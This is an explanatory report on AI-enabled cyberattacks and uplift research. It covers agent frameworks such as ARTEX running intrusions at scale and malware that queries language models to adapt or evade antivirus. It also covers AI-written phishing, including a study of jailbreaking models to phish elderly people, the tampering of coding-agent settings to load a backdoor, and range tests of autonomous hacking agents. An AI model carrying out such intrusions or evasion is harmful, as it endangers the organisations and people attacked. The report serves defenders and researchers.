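| Sign-in activity from the attackers' address by 17 October (Huntress) | almost 1,000 |
| At least one of these sign-ins succeeded (Huntress) | more than 300 |
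| Unauthorised sign-in already confirmed by 16 October (Huntress) | 162 |
| Attackers took customer data | not published |

In a statement four days after its alert, the FBI described the first figure, 2,250 tenants, as "attempted authentication", according to Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026). Some accounts of the alert instead say that the attackers had entered 2,250 tenants. The FBI's statement agrees with Microsoft, which also cautioned that a successful sign-in does not necessarily mean that the attackers took any data.

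In some tenants the attackers went further. Huntress saw one of the applications assign itself the highest administrator role, and the attackers added new credentials valid until 2028. ConnectWise could disconnect its own service, but each affected customer had to find and remove whatever the attackers left behind.

Storm-0940 also ran a separate password-spraying attack, trying likely passwords on many accounts. In five days it produced more than 151,000 failed logins to 327 accounts at eight organisations. Microsoft did not see the attack succeed, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026). The stolen application credentials worked much better because the customers' systems already trusted those applications. Nobody has publicly established how the group got the credentials.

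It is also unclear how much AI contributed to the 2,250 attempts. The sign-ins went through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which Huntress took as a sign of a script working through a list. An attacker with valid credentials for thousands of customers doesn't need a language model to try them one after another. Microsoft says ARTEX sped up the scanning, password spraying and abuse of the applications. Agents may have contributed more once the group was inside a tenant and had to decide what to do there.

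### Vapor Panda

Reports disagree even more about a campaign by Vapor Panda, a group that CrowdStrike links to China. In its report of 29 October, CrowdStrike described 11 days of attacks from one ARTEX controller on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) lists foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American defence firms among the targets.

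In its report, CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine organisations, where the attackers installed a backdoor, a hidden program that lets them return. The company told the news site CyberScoop that about 70% of the more than 200 targets, or some 140, were compromised. That figure includes cases where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attack had succeeded, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The true number of compromises is probably higher than the nine confirmed, but 140 is an estimate.

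### Human involvement, skill and success

Human involvement looks similar in GTG-1002 and the ARTEX campaigns. People chose the targets and made important decisions during the intrusions, while agents carried out most of the steps. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which Vapor Panda's operator gave the agents instructions in Chinese, sometimes for specific tasks such as extracting administrators' passwords. Anthropic put the agents' share of the work in GTG-1002 at 80 to 90%, but nobody has published a comparable figure for ARTEX.

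ARTEX lets one person attack many organisations at once, as Vapor Panda did. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on tracking attackers, said that a person typing commands typically manages up to 40 an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Many of those commands may be retries or dead ends, so an attacker's success doesn't rise in proportion to the number of commands.

ARTEX also requires less skill than GTG-1002 did, at least to set up the attack. In January 2026, the Congressional Research Service warned in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026) that agents could let less sophisticated criminals carry out large attacks that normally required teams of skilled hackers. The FBI now says that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate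 Cyberattacks* (2026).

The public cases support this only in part. Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda have been active since 2021, and Meyers described Vapor Panda as sophisticated before it adopted ARTEX, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. The attacks on the South Korean banks are better evidence, because CrowdStrike thinks a single person was probably responsible. But that person also wrote detailed instructions for penetration testing and asked an AI model for a security researcher's résumé, so they may not have been a beginner. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reports that South Korean police have arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations, mostly with ARTEX. Their level of skill would be useful to know.

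The success rates are hard to compare. GTG-1002 broke into a small number of its roughly 30 targets. Vapor Panda's confirmed success rate is below 5%, but CrowdStrike gave CyberScoop a figure of about 70%. ARTEX could look much worse or much better than the earlier campaign, depending on which figure is used. The attackers also chose different targets and sometimes started with stolen keys, both of which can affect success more than the framework does. The ARTEX campaigns reached more organisations, but nobody has shown that an ARTEX attack on any one organisation is more likely to succeed.

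### Speed at the expense of stealth

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said on 24 November that current frameworks "trade stealth for speed". A careful human intruder in Harrow's network might send a few requests an hour and try to look like an employee. Agents send bursts of requests, retry immediately when something fails and interact with almost everything they find. Google saw one ARTEX sequence produce 27 events in 23 seconds. Microsoft found that the rapid retries and sudden jumps between stages stand out in a network's records.

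An attack's noise helps defenders only if it triggers a response. When Storm-0940 sprayed passwords, automatic lockouts stopped almost 98% of the attempts without anyone having to read an alert. But the same group also signed in more than 200 times in under four minutes with stolen application credentials, which the customers' systems accepted. If a security employee takes half an hour to confirm an alert, an attack this fast will be over long before they can disconnect the application.

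The noise is also partly a design choice, since ARTEX does nothing to hide its activity by default. The National Cyber Security Centre warned that future frameworks may be harder to detect if their developers design them for stealth.

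## What does AI add to malware and to the deception of victims?

An intruder who has reached Harrow Freight's server usually leaves malware (a harmful program) there to copy files, record passwords or wait for orders. News reports use "AI malware" for different things. A criminal may have used a model to write the program, which then runs without any AI. The program may contact a model while it runs on Harrow's server and carry out the commands it receives. Or the program may be ordinary, with an AI agent operating it from the attacker's computer, as in the CyberStrikeAI attack on educational institutions.

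These arrangements look different to a defender. Malware that a model wrote behaves like any other program, so Harrow's security software would probably treat it the same way. Malware that contacts a model has to send traffic to wherever the model runs, and Harrow could notice and block that traffic. When an agent operates the malware from outside, Harrow's server exchanges data only with the attacker's machine, just as it would if a person were typing the commands.

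### Malware written with AI

Analysts usually recognise AI-written malware by traces the model leaves in the code. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two programs used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contained AI-written filler to disguise their purpose, but comments in CANFAIL's code identified the filler. A more careful attacker would delete such comments, so nobody knows what share of new malware is written by AI.

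Attackers who use a company's hosted model can also reveal their operations to that company. The Iranian state group TEMP.Zagros had relied on public hacking tools until it began developing its own malware with help from Google's Gemini. It gave Gemini a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in November 2025 that this disclosure had helped Google disrupt the group's campaign.

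### Malware that calls a model while it runs

Ordinary malware can only follow instructions that its author wrote in advance. If it is written to look for Harrow's payroll in a folder named "Payroll", but the firm keeps it in one named "Wages 2026", the malware will find nothing. Malware that calls a model could send the model the list of folders and receive a command to copy the right one. The model therefore lets malware run commands that fit the machine it is on.

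The first malware that Google saw calling a language model in a live operation made little use of this advantage. The Russian state group APT28 used this malware, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine in 2025. PROMPTSTEAL used an open-weight model hosted on Hugging Face to generate commands for collecting information about the computer and copying documents from common folders. The requests to the model were always the same, so APT28 could probably have written the commands itself instead of using a model.

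PROMPTSPY, a backdoor for Android phones, is a clearer example of what a model can add. The security company ESET identified it in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*. Phones arrange their screens differently, so a program that always taps the same spot will often miss the button it needs. PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a goal and a description of the screen. Gemini returns an action, such as a tap or a swipe, and where on the screen to perform it. The malware performs the action and sends a description of the new screen.

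ESET found that PROMPTSPY used this loop to keep itself in the phone's list of recent apps. The goal is separate from the fixed instructions, so Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks the developers designed the loop for other tasks too. PROMPTSPY can also record a victim's PIN or lock pattern, which needs no model. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY on Google Play and identified no infected phones in its report.

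Calling a model also makes the malware easier to detect or block, because it has to send traffic out of the victim's network. A payroll server doesn't normally need to contact an AI provider, so Harrow could block such connections from its servers without inconveniencing anyone. The same traffic would look normal on the laptop of an employee who uses a chatbot all day.

If every copy of the malware uses the same account, the provider can also disable the AI functions in all of them by closing that account. PROMPTSPY's developers prepared for this by letting operators send it new access keys, and APT28 probably used stolen keys for PROMPTSTEAL. Criminals also sell access to models through underground shops, for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens (fragments of text), according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Some of this access comes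 from company cloud accounts that the criminals have broken into. In the worst cases, the companies' bills reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse.

An attacker could avoid the provider by including an open-weight model in the malware, but the one PROMPTSTEAL used has 32 billion parameters, which take up 64 gigabytes at two bytes each. A file that large is hard to deliver to a victim's computer unnoticed. Running the model on the attacker's own server solves this problem but brings back the outgoing traffic.

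The model's output is also unreliable. PROMPTSTEAL ran the commands it received from the model without checking them. If each command is right 95% of the time, a sequence of ten works about 60% of the time. Malware that reads error messages can try again, but each new attempt requires another call to the model.

Google and others have documented at least six programs that call a model, and only two of them are known to have reached victims:

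| Program | What the model supplies | Used on victims? |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | New versions of the program's own code | No known use; still in development in 2025 |
| PromptLock | Scripts to search, copy and encrypt files | No known use; a research prototype |
| HONESTCUE | Code to download and start other malware | Not established; probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Commands to collect system information and documents | Yes, in Ukraine |
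| QUIETVAULT | A search for further passwords and keys | Yes |
| PROMPTSPY | Taps and swipes on a phone | Not established |

The malware PROMPTFLUX was meant to have Gemini rewrite its code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. One version was meant to do this every hour. In the samples Google examined in June 2025, the developers had switched off the function that would have installed the new code, and the malware could not yet compromise a device or network.

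Researchers at New York University built the ransomware PromptLock to show that such a program was possible. ESET found it and at first mistook it for an active threat, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*. The mistake is understandable, because an analyst can't tell from a working prototype's code whether anyone has used it on a victim.

QUIETVAULT avoids some of the drawbacks by using AI tools that the victim has already installed. It steals programmers' access keys, then uses those tools to look for more secrets on the same machine. The attacker needs no account with an AI provider, and traffic from the tools is normal on a programmer's computer.

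Attackers may have little reason to put a model inside malware when they can connect ordinary malware to an agent running elsewhere. The agent can adapt to the victim's machine without making that machine contact an AI provider, and it can have far more computing power than a program hidden on a phone or laptop. In a 2026 case, attackers used agents to break into a cloud system and then plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials in less than six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.

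### Phishing and impersonation

Spear phishing is phishing aimed at a particular person. Researching each of Harrow's 150 employees for half an hour would take a criminal 75 hours, so most criminals would instead send everyone the same message about an unpaid invoice. A model can do the research in minutes, so a message to the payroll clerk can mention her manager and the software she uses.

State groups already use AI to research targets and plan how to deceive them. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that the Iranian group APT42 gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would draw the person into conversation. The North Korean group UNC2970, which poses as corporate recruiters, used Gemini to look up technical jobs and salaries at defence companies. Another group searched for particular email addresses and soon afterwards sent phishing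 messages to all of them.

AI also removes the clumsy language that recipients have long relied on to spot deceptive messages from foreign senders. APT42 used Gemini to translate messages and understand unfamiliar local phrases. Models can keep up a believable conversation as well, so an attacker can build trust over several messages before sending anything harmful. Software can do this with hundreds of people at a time, while a human fraudster can manage only a few.

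*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested phishing emails on 101 participants, divided into four groups. Generic phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click on the link. Emails by human experts got 54% to click, as did emails that AI had researched and written without help. AI emails that a person had checked or improved got 56% to click.

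With about 25 people in each group, the two-point advantage of human help amounts to less than one person. The trial's main finding is that AI could produce emails about as effective as an expert's with far less human work, but it doesn't show that AI writes more persuasively than people. A click also doesn't mean that an attack has succeeded, since the recipient may still refuse to enter a password.

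The models in that trial are now old. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% fell for them. This rate can't be compared directly with the earlier 54%, because the people and the messages were different, and no group received emails written by human experts. The study shows that AI-written phishing works on some older people, but not whether it has improved since 2024.

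Attackers can also deceive victims on calls by using deepfakes, which are synthetic imitations of a real person's face or voice. A live deepfake changes the impostor's face or voice during the conversation, so they can answer questions. If Harrow's payroll clerk doubts a fake email from the director, a deepfake video call may wrongly reassure her. She would be safer ringing the director on a number she already has.

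In the best-known case of deepfake fraud, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about US$25 million in early 2024 after a video call with people who looked like his colleagues. Hong Kong police believed that the criminals had made the footage beforehand from public recordings. A prepared video can give orders but cannot respond to an unexpected question, so the case is stronger evidence of what fake video can achieve than of what live impersonation can.

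### MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE

Google Threat Intelligence Group's November 2026 report describes attacks on cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe by a suspected North Korean group that it calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. The attackers posed as recruiters and invited people at these organisations to fake video-call sites. There, they persuaded their targets to run "diagnostic" scripts that supposedly fixed a technical problem but in fact gave the attackers access.

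The recruiters' photographs carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that identifies AI-generated images, according to Help Net Security. EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (2026) reports that Google thought a model had probably written the code that the scripts launched. AI thus helped with the disguise and probably the programming, but the victims started the malware themselves.

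The attackers then moved into the organisations' code repositories. They changed the settings for the coding agent Claude Code so that starting it downloaded a backdoor called SOMBERMEME. The attackers used Claude Code much as they might have used any trusted program that runs commands when it starts, and the attack did not depend on any decision by Claude.

A similar attack needed no coding assistant. Between April and May 2026, suspected North Korean attackers sent more than 250 emails to people at nearly 100 companies, offering jobs and coding assignments. The assignments contained settings that could start malware when someone opened the project in either of two code editors. One editor asked for permission first and the other did not, according to SC Media's *Suspected North Korean actors use fake ‘coding assignments’ to steal crypto*. Companies can reduce the danger by checking changes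 to a tool's settings as carefully as changes to code.

MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE did an unknown amount of damage. CoinLab's *Google reports AI-tool tampering in attacks on crypto firms* (2026) notes that the public account does not include victims' names or the amount stolen, and that Google's attribution is tentative.

### How ordinary is AI-written malware?

The record through 2025 largely supports sceptics who argue that most AI-written malware is ordinary and that existing defences catch it. According to CPO Magazine's summary of several reports from that year, attackers used AI almost entirely for support tasks, such as polishing phishing messages. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had still not seen state groups gain capabilities that fundamentally changed the threat.

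There is also a technical reason to expect existing defences to keep working. Antivirus software recognises some malware by its code and some by its behaviour. A model can easily rewrite the code, but ransomware still has to encrypt large numbers of files, and security software can watch for that no matter who wrote the program. Some viruses could already change their own code in the early 1990s, so this ability adds less than it seems to.

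The claim that defences catch AI-written malware is partly circular, however, because researchers mostly study samples that somebody has caught. Nobody counts the programs that escape detection, and analysts may mistake AI-written programs for human work if they contain no obvious traces of a model. The sceptics' evidence is good for the programs researchers have examined, but researchers can't use it to calculate a detection rate for AI-written malware as a whole.

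Ordinary malware can also do a lot of damage if enough people run it. Contagious Interview, a North Korean campaign, compromised 30,000 devices and stole at least $10.71 million in cryptocurrency, according to The Hacker News' *Contagious Interview Campaign Compromises 30,000 Devices, Steals $10.71M in Crypto* (2026). These totals don't measure AI's contribution, but they suggest that an attacker who can deceive many people has little need for novel malware.

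The sceptical view is therefore more convincing about code than about deception. Security software may stop the program that a fake recruiter sends a job applicant, but it can't verify that the recruiter is real. By September 2026, John Hultquist of Google was assuming that all attackers used AI in some way and benefited from it. This is an expert's assumption and doesn't establish how large the benefit is. Judging by Heiding and Lermen's first trial, the benefit probably includes cheaper, more personal phishing.

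## How much does AI help a person to attack?

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give AI to some people, withhold it from others and have everyone attack the same systems. If the AI is assigned at random, the two groups should be about equally skilled, and a large enough difference in their results can be attributed to the AI. RAND, an American research institute, ran such a trial for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

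### RAND's trial

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI and half could not. The participants were either novices or technical people, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. UK AISI wanted to study attackers below expert level, so the trial did not measure how much AI helps professional hackers.

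The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots rather than agents. The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They included three complete attack chains, in which each step depends on the one before, like the route from Harrow Freight's tracking site to its payroll.

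On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The differences in completion rates were generally not statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly have produced them.

Results on the harder chains could not have shown a moderate amount of help, because someone who got two thirds of the way through a chain with AI, instead of a tenth, would still count as a failure. Results for the separate questions within each chain are more informative. Novices gained most on the first questions, a pattern that Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people a mixture of basic skills and motivation to carry on. Such help does little for the attack as a whole if the bottleneck is a later stage.

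Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either. They are also hard to interpret because they include only people who finished. If AI helped some weaker novices finish who would otherwise have failed, their slow times would count only in the AI group, and the comparison would understate how much time AI saves a given person.

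Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at some point, and 40% of those (about 16 of the roughly 78 people with AI) needed three or more further messages. The refusals slowed participants down, so the trial measured how much models help with their safeguards on. An attacker running an open-weight model might meet fewer refusals, but the model might also be weaker.

### What an insignificant result means

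Researchers use a significance test to calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if AI made no difference. They usually call the result significant if this would happen less than 5% of the time. A trial can miss that threshold because AI doesn't help, or because too few people took part to distinguish real help from luck.

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will find a significant result when an effect of a given size exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. Suppose that 30% of novices complete a chain unaided and that AI raises this to 48%, an increase of 18 points. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

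(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.48 × 0.52) ÷ 0.18² ≈ 110

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket reflects how much results vary from person to person, and the last term is the square of the effect size. The trial would need about 220 novices in total. RAND's study had 157 participants of all skill levels.

If half of the participants were novices, split evenly between the two conditions, each group had about 39 of them. If AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points, a trial of that size would find a statistically significant effect less than 40% of the time.

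With the same assumed numbers, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) runs from −3 to +39 percentage points. It includes both no effect and an effect that would more than double the novices' success rate. The 30% starting rate and the even split are only assumptions for this example, but the range would be wide with any realistic split of 157 people.

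Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people, so detecting the 5-point rise among technical participants would take nearly 1,400 in each group. The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less precise, because it combines the uncertainty of both estimates. In the example, the 13-point gap between the two estimates would have a margin of error of about 30 points either way.

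The trial does rule out some large effects. Almost none of the participants with AI completed the harder chains, so the chatbots of 2025 did not let most novices carry out a difficult attack from start to finish.

### RAND's re-test

That finding was soon out of date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes how RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the trial had mostly failed at the harder ones, even with a chatbot and eight hours. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only to get around programs that had frozen.

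The models were newer than those in the trial. An agent had also replaced the chatbot, so a novice no longer had to copy commands correctly and describe errors well to succeed.

RAND did not test the two changes separately, but other experiments suggest that both matter. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) tested four agent harnesses with each of three Claude models on the same hacking challenges. The results varied sharply between harnesses, except with the weaker models, where every harness did about equally badly.

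*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with the same harness on reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models in RAND's trial, averaged 2.2 out of 7 on one program and 3.2 on the other. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 6.6 and 6.0. A good harness would therefore probably not have been enough for RAND's participants to succeed in 2025.

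The re-test had no novices and no control group, and the researchers already knew that every challenge had a solution. A novice would have to install Claude Code, decide what to ask for, notice when it had stalled and judge whether it had succeeded. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install the agent could now solve these challenges. This is plausible given how simple their prompts were, but nobody has tested it with a group of novices.

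RAND's earlier control group provides a rough comparison. Almost nobody in it completed the harder chains without AI, so if half of novices could complete them with Claude Code, the uplift would be nearly 50 percentage points. A trial with fewer than 20 people in each group would probably detect an effect that large. A repeat with agents could therefore be smaller than the first trial, which was too small to detect the modest help that chatbots gave.

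The re-test itself also has problems. In at least one attempt, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target. Sperisen and colleagues point out that real attackers could benefit in the same way if a victim doesn't clean up properly after an earlier break-in. The targets also had no defender who might notice the agent and shut it out. The re-test is therefore good evidence about neglected, unpatched systems, but much weaker evidence about a company with an alert security team.

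### Other studies of people

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 experts and 24 novices. Each person had to reverse engineer two small programs and explain how to obtain a secret file, with AI help on only one program, chosen at random. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, with GPT-4o as the default. The researchers scored each explanation out of eight and divided the score by the minutes spent.

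In a study by Basque and colleagues, novices gained understanding about 98% faster with AI, a significant improvement. Experts showed no significant change, and the AI's false claims sometimes misled them, especially claims about vulnerabilities. The exact size of the novices' gain is doubtful because the paper gives their rate without AI as 0.04 points a minute in one place and 0.06 in another. Their rate with AI was 0.07, so the gain would be far smaller if the higher figure is correct. The novices also had two years' experience on average, so they were not complete beginners.

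Basque and colleagues found no significant difference between novices with AI and the experts, and say that the novices matched the experts. That doesn't follow, because a study of 48 people can easily miss a real gap. Concluding from RAND's trial that AI has no effect is the same mistake.

Doria and colleagues avoided this problem when they gave the same two programs to AI agents working alone. They used a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out a shortfall larger than a limit set in advance, in this case one point out of seven. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K3 passed the test on both programs when compared with the ten people who had gained understanding fastest. The agents took about 11 minutes on each program, while the people averaged 75 minutes on one and 47 on the other.

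This result suggests how much help is available to someone who can hand over the task, though it doesn't measure uplift, because no person was using the agents. People often get less help than that from a model. In the study by Tang and colleagues, 41 participants in a 24-hour hacking competition could use an AI assistant, and the researchers read their 2,299 messages. Many participants asked vague questions or left out information the model needed. Afterwards, they trusted AI less and complained of its flawed reasoning and invented facts. The best agent working alone, however, scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, enough for second place, at a cost of about $96.

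Everyone in that study had access to AI, so it can't show how they would have done without it. But it does offer an explanation for RAND's weak results. A trial with chatbots measures both what the model knows and how well people can question it and follow its advice.

Research on biology has found a similar gap between knowledge and practice. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on biology tasks done at a computer as novices with only the internet, although the models often did better alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a laboratory trial with 153 novices, in which 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without completed the whole procedure. This laboratory result is a poor guide to hacking with agents, because a chatbot can't do the physical work in a laboratory, while an agent can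 carry out nearly every step of an intrusion itself.

In the largest comparison, a three-day competition held in November 2025 by the hacking-exercise company Hack The Box, teams using AI agents and teams of people alone attempted the same 36 challenges. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports that teams with AI completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks in the same time. Among elite teams, those with AI completed up to 4.1 times as many, while less-skilled teams had weaker results.

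Teams registered in one group or the other, so the groups may have differed in skill or enthusiasm beforehand. The analysis included 1,078 teams, which reduces the effect of luck but doesn't make the groups comparable. "Up to" also refers to the best result, not the average.

| Study | People | Comparison without AI | Form of AI | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technical people | Separate group, at random | Chatbots, 2025 | Novices +18 points and technical people +5 on the easiest chain, generally not significant |
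| Basque and colleagues | 24 novices and 24 experts | Same people on another program, at random | Assistant in a reverse-engineering tool, 2024 models | Novices about 98% faster, no significant change for experts |
| Tang and colleagues | 41 competitors, mostly undergraduates | None | Chat assistant | Poor prompts held people back |
| Hack The Box | 1,078 teams | Separate teams, not at random | Agents under human oversight, 2025 | Elite teams gained most |

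### Do novices or experts gain more?

RAND's trial and the reverse-engineering study both suggest that AI helps less skilled people more, which narrows the gap between them and experts. This is unsurprising, because a chatbot that explains how to read a network scan saves a novice hours but tells an expert nothing new. Non-experts benefited in defensive work too. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri, 2025) found that AI help improved the performance of 58 people who had to spot phishing emails or intrusions.

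The competition results suggest the opposite, and there is also a reason to expect that. An agent produces a lot of work quickly, some of it wrong. An expert can give it the right part of a problem and recognise a false result, while a beginner may spend hours following a wrong lead from the agent. In May 2026, people testing the most capable hacking models of the time said the models might still need significant human expertise to work well, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

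The answer also depends on how one measures the gain. Suppose an agent lets a novice break into four firms like Harrow in a month instead of one, and an expert into 20 instead of ten. The novice's output has quadrupled while the expert's has only doubled, so AI has narrowed the gap in relative terms. But the expert has gained more in absolute terms, with ten extra victims a month compared with the novice's three.

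Skill with AI is partly separate from skill at hacking. In the competition that Tang and colleagues studied, some people who knew little about hacking but had often used AI for security problems achieved competitive scores, while people with moderate hacking knowledge and little practice with AI solved few challenges. The groups were small and participants rated their own expertise, but the results suggest that "novice" is too broad a category. A novice hacker who uses coding agents every day may gain much more from AI than one who has never used a command line.

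The agents of 2026 probably help this kind of novice more than the chatbots did, at least against poorly defended systems. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a man who often gave his agent only vague orders and left it to find the weaknesses and write the exploits. Nobody knows what he could have done without the agent, but his prompts show little sign of the skills such attacks used to require.

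In Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, the least skilled attackers had used its models for about 16 techniques and the most skilled for about 20 (Davison, 2026, *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats*). This small difference is consistent with AI levelling attackers' abilities, but it could also mean that skilled attackers ask AI for help only when they need it.

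Over several years, AI may also affect how many people become experts. CyLab Academy (2026), which runs hacking competitions for students, compared its results from 2021 to 2026. Recent newcomers started out stronger than any earlier group. But students who returned after AI tools became common improved at nearly half the rate of those who had returned before. The results reflect both students' own skill and their tools' help, so the recent newcomers may have had better tools rather than more skill. If the slower improvement is real, AI may be producing more capable beginners and fewer of the experts who can direct it against a difficult target.

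None of these studies randomly assigned access to 2026 agents among both novices and experts. On current evidence, novices have probably gained more than experts against neglected systems, where an agent can do nearly everything. Experts may have gained more where someone has to choose between many possible routes of attack or recognise that the agent is wrong, but the evidence for this is mainly one company's competition and testers' impressions.

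## How much can an agent do without a person, and how fast is that growing?

An agent can make up for a beginner's missing skills only if it can carry out a whole attack without help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far agents get on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising or testing attacks. AISI gives the agent a goal and access to the network, then lets it work alone.

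### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a company network, has about 20 machines in four separate sections. The agent starts with a foothold inside and has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. At Harrow Freight, it would start with control of the web server. AISI has published different estimates of how long a human expert would need. Since April 2026, its estimate has been roughly 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* repeated that figure in July.

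Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer system that runs machinery in a factory or power station.

Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, completed half of The Last Ones on average but never finished it. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete runs. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for GPT-5.5 and for a newer version of Mythos Preview:

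| Model | The Last Ones: runs finished | The Last Ones: average steps | Cooling Tower: runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | not given | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | not given | 3 of 10 |

Ten runs are too few to measure the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview. If the versions were equally good, chance would still produce a gap of at least three runs about a quarter of the time. The first completion of Cooling Tower also points to an improvement. The April version got stuck on the ordinary office computers in that range, so its failure is not evidence of how well it could attack industrial machinery.

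Results for newer models come mostly from other tests. Claude Mythos 5, which followed in June, improved only modestly on cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, made a larger advance over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports tests of both models on ten long attack scenarios. Astra solved nine at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, compared with 27% for Sol. Irregular's scenarios differ from AISI's ranges, so these percentages don't show how Astra compares with Mythos Preview.

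### Why a small improvement can look like a leap

If an agent has a 95% chance of completing each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing all of them is 0.95^32, or about 19%. At 98% a step, the chance is 52%, so an improvement of three percentage points per step makes the agent nearly three times as likely to finish the attack.

On the same assumptions, finishing three runs in ten requires about 96.3% reliability per step, and finishing six in ten requires about 98.4%. The apparent doubling in Mythos Preview's success could therefore come from an improvement of about two percentage points in reliability per step. Someone who counted only finished runs would see no progress for a long time, then a sudden jump.

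But real steps vary in difficulty. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April, so the seven runs it didn't finish must have averaged about 18. If every step had carried the same risk, those runs would have averaged about 12. The model probably got through the early steps fairly reliably and then stalled on a few difficult ones. A chain's length is also a poor guide to its difficulty. The newer version finished Cooling Tower in three runs out of ten, which corresponds to only 84% reliability on each of its seven steps.

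Agents can also retry failed steps. If an agent that is 95% reliable at each step gets one independent second attempt, its chance of completing each one rises to 99.75%, and its chance of finishing all 32 rises from 19% to 92%. Learning to notice and recover from errors may therefore help an agent more than making slightly fewer of them. But second attempts are rarely independent. An agent that has misunderstood how Harrow's network is connected may repeat its mistake, and on a real network a failed attempt may alert someone.

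### Cyber time horizons

Two ranges give too few results to calculate a trend, so AISI uses time horizons instead. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Researchers estimate how long experts need for each of many tasks, have the model attempt them all, and fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer.

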